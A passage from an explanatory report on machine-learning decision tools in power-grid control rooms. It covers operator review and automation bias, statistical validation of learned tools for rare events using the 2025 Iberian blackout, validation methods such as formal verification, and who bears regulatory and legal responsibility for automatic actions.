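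Another scenario shows why relying on the human check can be risky. With ACAT available, an operator found a solution on the study computer that removed every violation. When he applied it to the simulated grid, he left out one step that he was confident he didn't need, and some violations remained.

The pilot helped find faults in an early prototype, but one person's reactions cannot show how operators in general respond to advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers but do not seem to have published it.

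GridOptions, a tool in real use at the Dutch-German system operator TenneT, gives somewhat better evidence. It searches for ways to relieve overloaded lines during the next 24 hours, mainly by rearranging connections in substations. It shows several strategies with the evidence for and against each. The operator can see which lines would be overloaded under each strategy, then open a drawing of the exact switching actions.

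Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Four completed every task without help, and the other four finished after asking questions. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated usability and workload. They gave usability an average of 92 out of 100 and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent performance in the earlier tasks. Viebahn also works for TenneT.

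These results show that operators can use the tool comfortably, but not whether they would catch its mistakes, because the test never included a poor recommendation. The three operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to operate. Skipping it saves time, but would remove the last check on a day when the tool's plan differed from the usual one.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) adds a little evidence from outside the power industry. It used a simulated control room and found that participants who understood the AI better also had better situational awareness. This is a correlation, and more capable participants may simply have done better at both. But participants also tended to regard the AI as extra work.

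AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids and railways, may lead to larger tests. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project's evaluation plan has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, and it includes simulated cyberattacks and failures and ways to measure trust and workload. Researchers do not yet seem to have published an experiment in which a large group of shift operators received both good and bad machine-learning advice.

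### Is advice safe?

Requiring a person to act on an advisory tool's output is a safeguard only if that person is likely to notice a mistake. An operator with automation bias may carry out a bad recommendation without checking it, or may miss a problem because the tool did not report it. Requiring approval does not help in the second case, because the operator has nothing to approve.

Operators can lose the habit of checking a tool's recommendations as the tool improves. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in 500 is bad and a proper check takes three minutes. Operators would spend about 25 hours checking for each mistake they found. At 20 recommendations a shift, an operator would see a mistake about once in 25 shifts, and checking would seem like a waste of time in the other 24. If the tool were ten times as reliable, finding each mistake would take 250 hours.

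The purpose of these tools also conflicts with careful review. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, looked at AI partly as a way to deal with data overload and the growing mental load on operators. A tool can reduce that load only if operators stop doing some of their previous work. Khuhro contrasts a tool that operators can trust with one they "have to second-guess", but human review consists of second-guessing the tool.

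Operators can also lose track of the grid while the tool is working well. Anderson and colleagues define situational awareness as noticing what has changed, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Operators do all of this when they work out a plan themselves, but can skip most of it when they approve a finished one. One of Svensson's interviewees expected operators to have "a more withdrawn role in everyday tasks", and then to have to step in without support when something goes wrong.

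The participant in the PNNL pilot had the opposite problem, ignoring the tool even when it might have helped. One would expect this with an unreliable prototype, and it is poor evidence that operators will stay vigilant once a tool has been right for a year.

Advisory status may also weaken the checks on the software. A tool that only recommends actions is not a remedial action scheme (RAS), so it does not need the review that a RAS must pass before entering service. If its developers rely on the operator to catch mistakes, and the operator assumes the developers have tested it thoroughly, a mistake could go unnoticed.

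### Can design and training keep review real?

Supporters of advisory tools reply that these are faults of poor interfaces and training. One remedy is to make operators form a view before they see the computer's answer. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested something like this in a task unrelated to power grids. Participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. The initial decisions of those who had more information about the situation matched the AI's answer more often. The information also affected how often participants switched to the AI's answer after seeing it. In this part of the experiment, the AI was always right, so switching was never a mistake.

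Another approach is to let the operator do more than accept or reject a plan. GridOptions already shows competing strategies, and *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes that operators steer the search as well. An operator might hold the layout of one substation fixed, ask for a new set of plans, and then use the result to set the next condition. Someone who has done this will probably understand the final plan much better than someone who has only approved it.

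Koster and colleagues asked TenneT's operators to think aloud in the control room and found that their decisions depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecasts were. A day ahead, operators have time to compare plans, but the forecasts may still be wrong. Close to real time, the problem is much clearer, but there is little time to solve it. The researchers' proposed design for an unplanned outage gives the AI less than five minutes to calculate a response. Careful review is therefore more practical for day-ahead plans than in emergencies, when a bad recommendation could do the most damage. The design is still a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it helps operators catch errors.

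Training could help operators learn what a particular model gets wrong. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) presents PNNL's plans, including a course in which staff sort examples that a model has classified correctly and incorrectly, and look for what the errors have in common. This would give operators some of the information about confidence and familiarity that a recommendation alone lacks. They would have to repeat at least part of the course whenever an update changed the model's weak points.

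PNNL is also preparing about 12 hours of training in critical thinking, with simulated emergencies. Researchers will record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal list. The score is the number of correct displays opened divided by the total of correct, unnecessary and missing ones. An operator who opens four of five correct displays and one unnecessary one scores 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. An operator who approves a recommendation without opening any of the correct displays would score zero, so the score could also help detect habitual approval.

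*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing such tools step by step so that operators can learn and build trust. First impressions may matter a good deal. The PNNL participant's opinion of ACAT settled within a few trials. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a student thesis based on only three interviews, suggests that people start deciding how far to trust such a system before it is in use.

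The most direct test would be to mix wrong recommendations into simulator training without warning the operators, and count how many they catch. Utilities could repeat the test after operators had used the tool for a year, long enough for any habit of approving its advice to form.

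## Can a learned tool be validated for rare grid events?

An operator who has stopped checking a tool's advice depends on the tests the tool passed before it reached the control room. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) list accuracy among six qualities a new tool needs before staff will accept it. But a tool's average accuracy over all cases is weak evidence of its accuracy in the few that could lead to a blackout.

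Suppose a learned tool screens 100,000 grid conditions, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Tool flags the case | Tool passes the case as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (20) | 10 | 10 |
| Safe (99,980) | 90 | 99,890 |

The tool is right in 99,900 of 100,000 cases, which makes it 99.9% accurate, but it misses half of the dangerous ones. A program that passed every case as safe would be 99.98% accurate, even though it would miss every dangerous case.

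A better tool could even have lower accuracy. If it flagged 1,000 cases, including all 20 dangerous ones, its 980 false alarms would reduce its accuracy to 99.02%. Conventional software could then run the full calculation on those 1,000 cases and clear the false alarms. The important measure is the share of dangerous cases the tool misses, and here there are only 20 examples from which to estimate it. Even a tool that caught all 20 could have a true miss rate of almost 14%.

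### How many successes are enough?

That 14% is an upper limit with 95% confidence. Let p be the chance that a tool fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

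p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tool needs about 3,000 successes in a row to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A scheme that acts five times a year would take 600 years to reach that number. If it failed once along the way, it would need about 4,700 trials, which would take about 950 years.

The trials also have to be independent, and test runs often aren't. The software layer around the Greek language-model assistant enforced its rules in all 590 test runs, which would put its failure rate below about 0.5% if the runs were independent. But they consisted of 118 tasks, each run five times. If repeats of a task tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent trials is closer to 118, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 2.5%.

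Comparing the tool with human operators does not solve this problem. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in their career, so there is no good record of human failure rates either.

### What older schemes had instead

The older automatic schemes could not have passed this test in the field. The lines around the Jim Bridger plant have about 42 faults a year, so collecting 3,000 would take 71 years, and most of those faults would only test whether the scheme avoids a false trip. Computed dispatch runs every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, but nearly always in ordinary conditions.

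Engineers relied instead on simulated faults whose correct response they already knew, and on a rule they could read. For a given arming level, the Jim Bridger scheme has to shed one more megawatt for each extra megawatt of flow, so an engineer who has checked the calculation at two flows can predict its result at any flow in between. A neural network's output, however, may rise or fall sharply between two tested points.

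This evidence applies only to conditions that planners thought of and modelled correctly. The largest European blackout in two decades began in conditions that had passed the usual studies.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, puts the number of people affected at 55 million. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026, and none of the causes it identified involved machine learning.

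High voltage caused the blackout. Voltage depends mainly on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment twice in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, but lightly loaded lines can supply it. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so each region needs its own means of controlling voltage.

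Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout* (since updated to draw on the final report), Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that plants with a power factor of 0.98 absorb 0.203 megavars for each megawatt they produce. A 500 MW drop in output therefore removes about 100 megavars of absorption and raises the voltage.

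| Time | What happened | What acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Iberia's grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz | A power converter's controls |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Iberia swung against eastern Europe at about 0.2 Hz | A well-known natural mode |
| During and after the swings | Lines returned to service, exports fell and some reactors went out of service | Operators |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW | Plant controls |
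| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW | Overvoltage relay |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Plants producing another 1,655 MW disconnected | Mainly overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:24 | Iberia fell out of step with Europe and lost its remaining connections | Line protection, while load shedding also operated |

The operators' manual response to the oscillations worked. They followed a protocol shared by the French and Spanish system operators, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing on the findings. But returning lines to service and reducing exports reduced the load on the lines, so voltage rose, though it stayed within the operating range.

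Operators also manually switched shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. They had taken some out of service when voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

The automatic actions made things worse more quickly. The plant equipment that tripped near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars, so its loss raised the voltage at neighbouring equipment, whose relays then tripped too. Just before that first trip, the nearby 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's 435 kV limit. Overvoltage relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the transmission voltage looks acceptable. Some relays also had the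 wrong settings. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements.

Automatic load shedding then responded to falling frequency, as designed. Bialek explains that disconnecting customers tended to raise voltage, because it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's simulations, which suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

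### What had engineers studied?

Engineers knew the 0.2 Hz oscillation well and had an agreed response to it. They had designed load shedding for a shortage of generation. Digital Substation reports that the grid also met the n−1 rule that morning by the system operators' own calculations. According to the business school Alba, the regional centres that check plans across borders had declared the grid secure.

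Those calculations did not cover the way the grid failed. Ordinary contingency analysis computes flows and transmission voltages once the grid has settled after a loss, but not the voltage at each plant's overvoltage relay in the seconds before it settles. Researchers had paid much more attention to low voltage than to high voltage, and Bialek describes the interaction between the oscillations and voltage stability as unexpected. Operators largely could not see small rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected as voltage rose.

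ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind, but it may still have been foreseeable. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes a surge on 22 April in which voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, passed 440 kV in places and caused disconnections. On 28 April, Spain had fewer large generators controlling voltage than on any other day recorded that year, because one had become unavailable the night before and nobody scheduled a replacement. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in how readers divide the blame, but the surge and the missing generator are matters of record.

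EPRI notes that the public investigation reports available for its review did not identify which lines the day-ahead studies assumed would return to service. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and each one could have moved the grid further from the case planners had examined.

A learned tool would have had trouble finding this pattern in past blackouts, since Europe had no earlier example of it. Less than three weeks later, high voltage caused another European blackout, in North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the grid there had been running above its 420 kV limit until every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped.

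Official incident records would not have helped much either. The panel's classification of the event, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), counts high voltage as a violation only once it has lasted 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, and the earlier oscillations met none of the criteria. Developers who used those categories for their training data would have labelled the half-hour before the cascade as normal.

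### When the simulator is wrong

Real examples are so rare that developers have to train and test mostly on simulated ones. A simulator can supply 3,000 trials in far less than 600 years, but those trials only measure how often a tool fails in the simulator.

In Brazil's 2023 blackout, a 500 kV line tripped because of a relay problem, nearby lines followed, and about 30 million people lost power. The system operator had not known it was running the grid at such risk, because the models in its real-time tools did not represent solar and wind plants accurately. EPRI reports that the operator then reviewed and improved the models.

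A neural network trained on the earlier models would probably have learned the same error, and it might have classified the dangerous condition as safe even if it copied the simulator accurately. Its answers would have matched test cases from the same simulator, and more cases would only have narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong number.

Engineers correct their models with measurements from real events, but those measurements are often incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the Iberian panel as saying that some plant owners had no fault records, so the panel could not determine why their units had tripped. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to establish the exact order of events. After a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner went door to door collecting logs from thousands of solar inverters.

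### What each validation method can prove

Developers have several ways to get more evidence from limited data. Some work in principle on a grid of any size, so the last column gives the scale engineers have reached or what limits it.

| Method | What a good result proves | What it assumes | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | The tool gives the right answer for those events | Complete, synchronised records | A simulator of the Western Interconnection with 8,387 substations can replay old data |
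| Simulated contingencies | The tool gives the right answer in the listed cases | An accurate model and a good list | 2,000 connection points for overvoltage cascades |
| Importance sampling | The failure rate is about a certain value | Known odds for each kind of condition | Limited by the simulator |
| Adversarial search | A failure exists, if the search finds one | The failing inputs are physically possible | Limited by the simulator |
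| Out-of-distribution detection | Today's inputs differ from the training data | Danger is visible in those inputs | Limited by the measurements |
| Conformal prediction | An error range is wide enough, on average | New cases resemble the calibration cases | Does not depend on grid size |
| Formal verification | No input in a stated range breaks a stated limit | The range and the limit are the right ones | Exact proofs only for small or moderate cases |

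Replaying a recorded event works best for testing a tool that only predicts, because developers can compare each prediction with what happened next. If a tool would have acted differently from the operators, the recording can't show how the grid would have responded, so developers have to simulate everything after that point.

Albustami and Taha tested a method for simulating overvoltage cascades. It is a conventional calculation rather than a learned model, but a learned tool would have to match its results. For each possible event, the method calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short time before that relay would trip. The tests used four standard networks and a 2,000-point network that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that caused a further trip within that time, and it never declared a plant safe if that plant then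 tripped.

It also has a third answer, for plants whose relay settings or measurements are too uncertain to support a conclusion. This is useful in a grid with missing data. But the results come from comparison with more detailed simulations, and the large network is not a model of Spain's grid. The researchers also knew from the blackout which mechanism to look for.

### Looking for rare failures

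Importance sampling concentrates the tests where failures are likely, then corrects for having done so. Suppose stressed conditions make up 1% of all hours, and developers divide 10,000 simulations equally between stressed and ordinary hours. The tool fails in 25 of the 5,000 stressed cases and in none of the ordinary ones. Its estimated failure rate is:

(25 ÷ 5,000) × 1% = 0.005%

This is 1 in 20,000. With the same number of simulations chosen at random, developers would expect 0.5 failures on average, too few to estimate the failure rate.

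The estimate is weakest for ordinary hours. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 ordinary cases only puts the failure rate there below 0.06%, a limit 12 times the estimate for all hours combined. If the developers are wrong about which conditions are stressful, most failures could occur in the hours they classed as ordinary, where the tests found none. At 12:32, Spain's grid had voltages within limits and subsiding oscillations, so someone sorting cases by those two measures might well have classed it as ordinary.

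Adversarial search looks for inputs that make a tool fail, but it does not estimate how often failures occur. A program changes the inputs step by step, each time in the direction that increases the tool's error, until it finds a failure or reaches a stopping limit. The tool does fail on any inputs found this way, but engineers must check that those inputs could occur. A search that changes each meter reading separately may produce a combination that violates the laws of circuits. If the search finds no failure, a search from a different starting point still might.

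### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A tool may also meet conditions its developers never sampled, or a different mix of conditions from the one it learned. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Out-of-distribution detection compares each new set of inputs with the training data and warns if the two differ too much. If the tool ran every five minutes and the detector gave a false alarm on 1% of runs, operators would get about three false alarms a day, and the detector's owner would be tempted to make it less sensitive.

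A detector's inputs matter as much as its sensitivity. On the day of the Iberian blackout, solar output was similar to that of previous days and transmission voltages were within limits, so a detector that used only those inputs could have missed the danger. The number of generators controlling voltage would have been a much better clue, but a developer would have had to realise in advance that the detector needed it.

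Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's output, based on its past errors. Suppose a developer takes 999 past load forecasts for periods outside the model's training data, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 950th is 400 MW. A range of 400 MW either side of the next forecast will contain the actual load at least 95% of the time, even if the model is poor. This holds however the model works, as long as the next case comes from the same population as the 999.

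The guarantee is an average, so it has the same flaw as the accuracy figure in the first example. Over 100,000 forecasts it allows 5,000 misses, which could include all 20 dangerous cases. A developer could calibrate the range on dangerous cases alone, but would need at least 999 past examples to guarantee 99.9% coverage for them, and validation is difficult because such examples are scarce.

### Proving limits on a neural network

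Formal verification covers a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged if it is positive. A very small network of this kind might calculate a generator's output in megawatts from a single input x between 0 and 100:

y = 100 + max(0, x − 40) − 2 × max(0, x − 70)

Suppose the generator's limit is 125 MW. The network passes tests at x = 0, 50 and 100, with outputs of 100, 110 and 100 MW, but at x = 70 its output is 130 MW. A verifier finds this violation by treating each unit in the network as a switch that is either on or off. With the switches fixed, the network is a linear formula, and the verifier can calculate its highest value exactly.

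Two switches have at most four combinations, but 50 have about 10^15. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the problem still becomes very hard as networks grow. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) explains that exact methods usually work only for moderately sized neural networks with linear limits. The full equations for voltages and flows often make the problem intractable. Faster methods calculate an outer bound on the worst case, which is safe to rely on but may be too pessimistic to be useful. The paper adds worst-case limits to training so that the network learns to keep its largest violations small.

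*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) addresses a related problem, learning a function that judges whether a grid is stable. It uses rigorous verification for small systems and checks larger ones by sampling. It argues that success on enough small and medium systems makes a guarantee for the medium ones almost certain. This compromise may be reasonable engineering, but it falls short of a proof for the medium systems.

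Even a complete proof covers only the limit someone specified. A network proven to keep the 400 kV grid at or below 420 kV would have met its specification at Granada, where a relay tripped while the grid was at 417.9 kV. For a simple limit on output, engineers can put a runtime guard outside the network instead of verifying the network itself.

### What a retrained model inherits

Retraining changes the numbers inside a model, so the new version is a different function from the one that passed the tests. Repeating simulated tests, conformal calibration and formal proofs on the new version mainly takes computing time, but developers cannot rerun the old version's years in the field. If a scheme acts five times a year and its owner retrains the model every month, each version will face less than half an event on average before the next one replaces it.

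Some of the evidence for an old version can carry over to a new one if the two behave alike. Suppose tests have shown that the old version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the new version gives the same answer in 3,000 fresh, independent cases from the same mix of conditions. By the rule of three, the rate of disagreement is also below 1 in 1,000. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so its failure rate is below 2 in 1,000. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined limit is at least 90%. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so ordinary operating data is enough, but it provides little evidence about rare conditions unless the 3,000 cases include many of them.

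Comparing a model's new version with its old one also works only for small updates. Developers often retrain a model to correct mistakes, and then the two versions should disagree. If developers keep using the same test cases to find and fix those mistakes, a perfect score eventually shows only that the model has learned those cases. They need to test it on new cases that were not used in the retraining.

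An owner could avoid all this by never retraining the model, but the evidence would still become outdated as the grid changed. For the same reason, owners of remedial action schemes (RAS) must have them re-evaluated at least every five years.

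## Who answers for an automatic action that no operator approved?

Even a tool that has passed every test will sometimes be wrong. If the tool only gave advice, an investigation can begin with the operator who took it, but if the tool acted by itself, there is no approval to examine. The usual answer is that the organisation that put the tool into service is already responsible, though some people conclude from the lack of an approval that nobody would be.

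The answer depends on what "responsible" means. At least four meanings matter on a grid.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Who usually answers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Did a company break a reliability rule? | The registered organisation | A penalty and required improvements |
| Civil liability | Must someone pay for the loss? | The utility, sometimes a supplier | Damages |
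| Employment discipline | Did an employee fail at the job? | The employee | Retraining, dismissal or loss of a certificate |
| Explanation and repair | What went wrong, and how can it be prevented? | The control's owner | New settings, or removal from service |

### US rules bind organisations

American reliability standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, but Congress made them enforceable in 2005 under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. NERC registers each company for particular roles, such as balancing authority or transmission operator, and each requirement applies only to specified roles. FERC can impose penalties of more than $1.5 million a day for each violation. A company may hire a contractor to do the work, but it stays responsible for compliance unless the contractor has itself registered for the duty.

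Most requirements concern results or procedures, so it rarely matters whether a person or a machine moved the equipment. A balancing authority that stays outside its limit on area control error (ACE) for more than 30 minutes has broken the standard, whether a dispatcher, automatic generation control (AGC) or a learned forecast caused the error. A dispatch failure can also be serious without breaching that limit, as CAISO's was in 2016.

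The owner of a remedial action scheme (RAS) has more specific duties, including getting an outside review before the scheme enters service and analyzing each operation. Those duties might not apply to a learned controller. NERC's definition covers schemes that detect "predetermined" conditions, and a company could argue that triggers a model learned for itself are not predetermined.

For larger events, standard EOP-004 requires a report, generally within 24 hours. NERC also runs a voluntary event analysis programme to find causes and publish lessons without naming the company.

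### A penalty for what happened before the relays acted

The blackout of September 2011 led to several enforcement cases. The most relevant here is the one against the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in south-eastern California. When a 500 kV line tripped, its power moved onto the district's network and overloaded two transformers. Relays disconnected both within about 40 seconds. Nobody approved those trips, and the relays worked as engineers had set them.

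The joint FERC and NERC investigation focused on what people had failed to do beforehand. The district's contingency analysis had shown that losing one transformer would overload the other enough to trip it, but its operators were not watching the results. The district had also given too little weight to neighbouring networks in its planning studies.

In August 2014 FERC approved a $12 million settlement. The district paid $3 million to the US Treasury and NERC and had to spend the other $9 million to make its grid more reliable. It neither admitted nor denied the violations. The lack of an operator's approval did not excuse the district, and the investigators did not need to find an individual who had chosen to disconnect the transformers.

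### What an operator can still answer for

Standard PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, so utilities give the people on shift authority to cut off customers without first asking a manager.

That authority carries some personal responsibility. No operator could have stopped a trip that took 58 milliseconds, but an operator might have ignored an alarm or left a faulty function running. In that case, the employer can discipline the operator, and NERC can suspend or revoke a certificate for serious misconduct. Penalties under the reliability standards still go to the company.

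Adding an approval step can shift blame to operators without giving them more control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with little influence over an automated system get blamed when it fails. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a learned model's plan is in that position. The operator's name will be in the log, even though they had no real chance to find the mistake.

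### What customers can recover in New York

A utility can be responsible to its regulator for an outage and still owe its customers nothing. Its tariff, the terms of service that the state regulator approves, usually limits what it must pay for an interruption. In New York, Consolidated Edison's tariff has long protected it from claims for ordinary negligence, so a customer has to prove gross negligence to recover damages.

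In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), a customer's lawsuit over the 1977 blackout, New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding that the company was grossly negligent. After lightning struck transmission lines, the company's operator failed to disconnect enough load in time, despite warnings from the state's power pool. The trial judge had defined gross negligence as the failure to exercise even slight care.

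The same court narrowly limited who could sue. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on a dark basement stairway during the blackout. His contract with the company covered his apartment, but the stairs were covered by his landlord's contract. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the court held that the company owed Strauss no duty on the stairs, because it feared almost unlimited liability if millions of people could sue.

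If a learned model blacked out part of the city, a customer would therefore have to show that the company took hardly any care, perhaps by never testing the model or by leaving it running after earlier mistakes. Proving that the model was wrong would not be enough, and an unexplained error in a carefully tested model would probably not be either. Customers would bear most of the losses, much as they would after a relay failure.

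New York has since added a remedy that doesn't depend on fault. Under a 2021 law, residential customers can receive a $25 credit for each day of a widespread outage beyond the first 72 hours.

### What the supplier leaves with the utility

Commercial software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over some period, and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. If a model that costs a utility $400,000 a year causes $20 million of damage, a cap of one year's fees limits the utility's recovery to 2% of the damage. Contracts for control-room models are rarely public, so it is hard to know whether large utilities get better terms.

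Suppliers also tend to say publicly that authority stays with the customer. Emerald AI sells software that lets utilities ask data centres to use less power. Its head of product told Utility Dive that "Utilities retain full dispatch authority." That reassures utilities, but it would also help the supplier argue that a bad dispatch was not its decision.

The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has accepted a similar division. Its finance chief said it wanted to automate routine work but leave accountability with people. It also plans to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously but declined to say which ones, so outsiders cannot tell what those people would be accountable for.

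### An action that nobody can explain

Suppose a utility lets a learned controller switch shunt reactors, the coils that lower voltage, across a region. The controller disconnects a reactor while voltage is already high. Voltage rises further and a 200 MW solar plant trips. The engineers can't explain why the controller disconnected the reactor.

For the regulator, the utility is in breach if voltage went outside its limits for long enough, whether or not an operator approved the action. A court would look mainly at how much care the utility took, and the employer would look mainly at whether anyone ignored an alarm.

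Without an explanation of the mistake, the model is harder to repair than a programmed rule, in which an engineer could find the bad setting and correct it. Engineers can rerun the model on the same inputs, search for similar inputs that produce the same mistake, and add a runtime guard that stops it disconnecting reactors above a set voltage. They still won't know whether they have found one fault or one example of a larger fault. If that uncertainty is too great, the utility can make the model advisory again.

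Even this partial repair requires good records.

| Record | What an investigator can establish from it | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which function was running | The supplier replaces it and keeps no copy |
| Inputs | What the model received, including late or wrong readings | The utility stores only corrected or averaged data |
| Output | What the model requested, apart from what the equipment did | The log contains only the final command |
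| Limits | Whether the guard allowed, changed or blocked the request | Staff overwrite the old settings |
| Approval | Who allowed automatic operation, in which conditions and on what evidence | The minutes record a decision without its conditions |
| Later changes | Whether today's model is still the one that acted | An automatic update arrives after the event |

If the model always gives the same output for the same inputs, rerunning the stored version should reproduce the action. If the rerun gives a different result, one of the records is wrong or incomplete. Language models are harder to check this way. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes the difficulty of reproducing AI systems partly to models that are not deterministic and partly to the data, configurations and policies around them. When a model is not deterministic, its original output has to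 be kept because a second run may produce a different one.

Storage is a minor cost. A controller that reads 5,000 measurements every four seconds, at eight bytes each, generates about 864 megabytes a day, or 315 gigabytes a year. A neural network with ten million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so keeping twelve monthly versions adds very little.

Yet Wilden, whose expert doubted that most utilities could trace an AI system's actions, also reports that unauditable outputs are limiting utilities' wider use of AI. A post on Energy Central argues that a language model is a black box that cannot be audited. This argument confuses auditing a model with understanding its internal numbers. An auditor can check what the model received, what it requested and who let it act without that understanding, just as investigators can use recordings of a dispatcher's phone calls without knowing what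 the dispatcher was thinking.

A utility may have to explain an automatic action when its supplier has the evidence. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes this mismatch under EU law, using examples such as hiring and credit scoring. A utility that runs a model on its supplier's servers could easily be in the same position.

### Changes that bypass change control

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can update a model, and so change the recommendation an operator sees, without changing the baseline that the utility keeps under NERC's CIP-010 standard. Ampyx sells consulting to utilities, but the text of the standard partly supports the warning.

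Under CIP-010-4, the baseline for the more important control systems consists of the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change to them. A new model that arrives as a new software version would therefore count as a change, but a new file of model weights, a reworded prompt or an extra data source might not if the software version stays the same.

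A bigger weakness is that CIP-010 is a cyber security standard, so the utility has to check whether a change has weakened security controls. A retrained model could pass all these checks while giving worse advice about voltage.

Many advisory tools also fall outside the standard. NERC defines a critical cyber asset as one whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that reviews tomorrow's outages may not meet that definition, while a controller that switches reactors by itself very likely would. Giving a model automatic authority could therefore bring it under stricter change control than when it only advised operators.

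The related supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to plan for suppliers to disclose vulnerabilities and security incidents. It does not require notice when a supplier retrains a model, so a utility that wants such notice has to negotiate for it.

### New York asks for an inventory

State regulators are only starting to find out how utilities use AI. New York's Public Service Commission opened its review on 17 September 2026, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Despite the headline, the review is an inquiry rather than an audit with findings. The commission's order requires each utility to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies for them. Staff will then compare those policies with accepted governance frameworks.

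According to Utility Dive, the commission acknowledged that the extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear". It listed hallucinations, bias, configuration errors and brittleness among the risks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and identify whether each model is generative or classical machine learning. The first filings were due within 60 days, or by mid-November.

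For grid control, the type of model matters less than where its output goes. The order's definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions. An inventory would be much more useful if it separated forecasts that staff read on a screen from those that feed dispatch without review. Arizona is at an even earlier stage. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announced a docket in March to explore using AI in utilities' plants and distribution systems.

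### When the EU treats a grid model as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a "safety component" in managing and operating electricity supply. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An introductory recital describes a narrower group of systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

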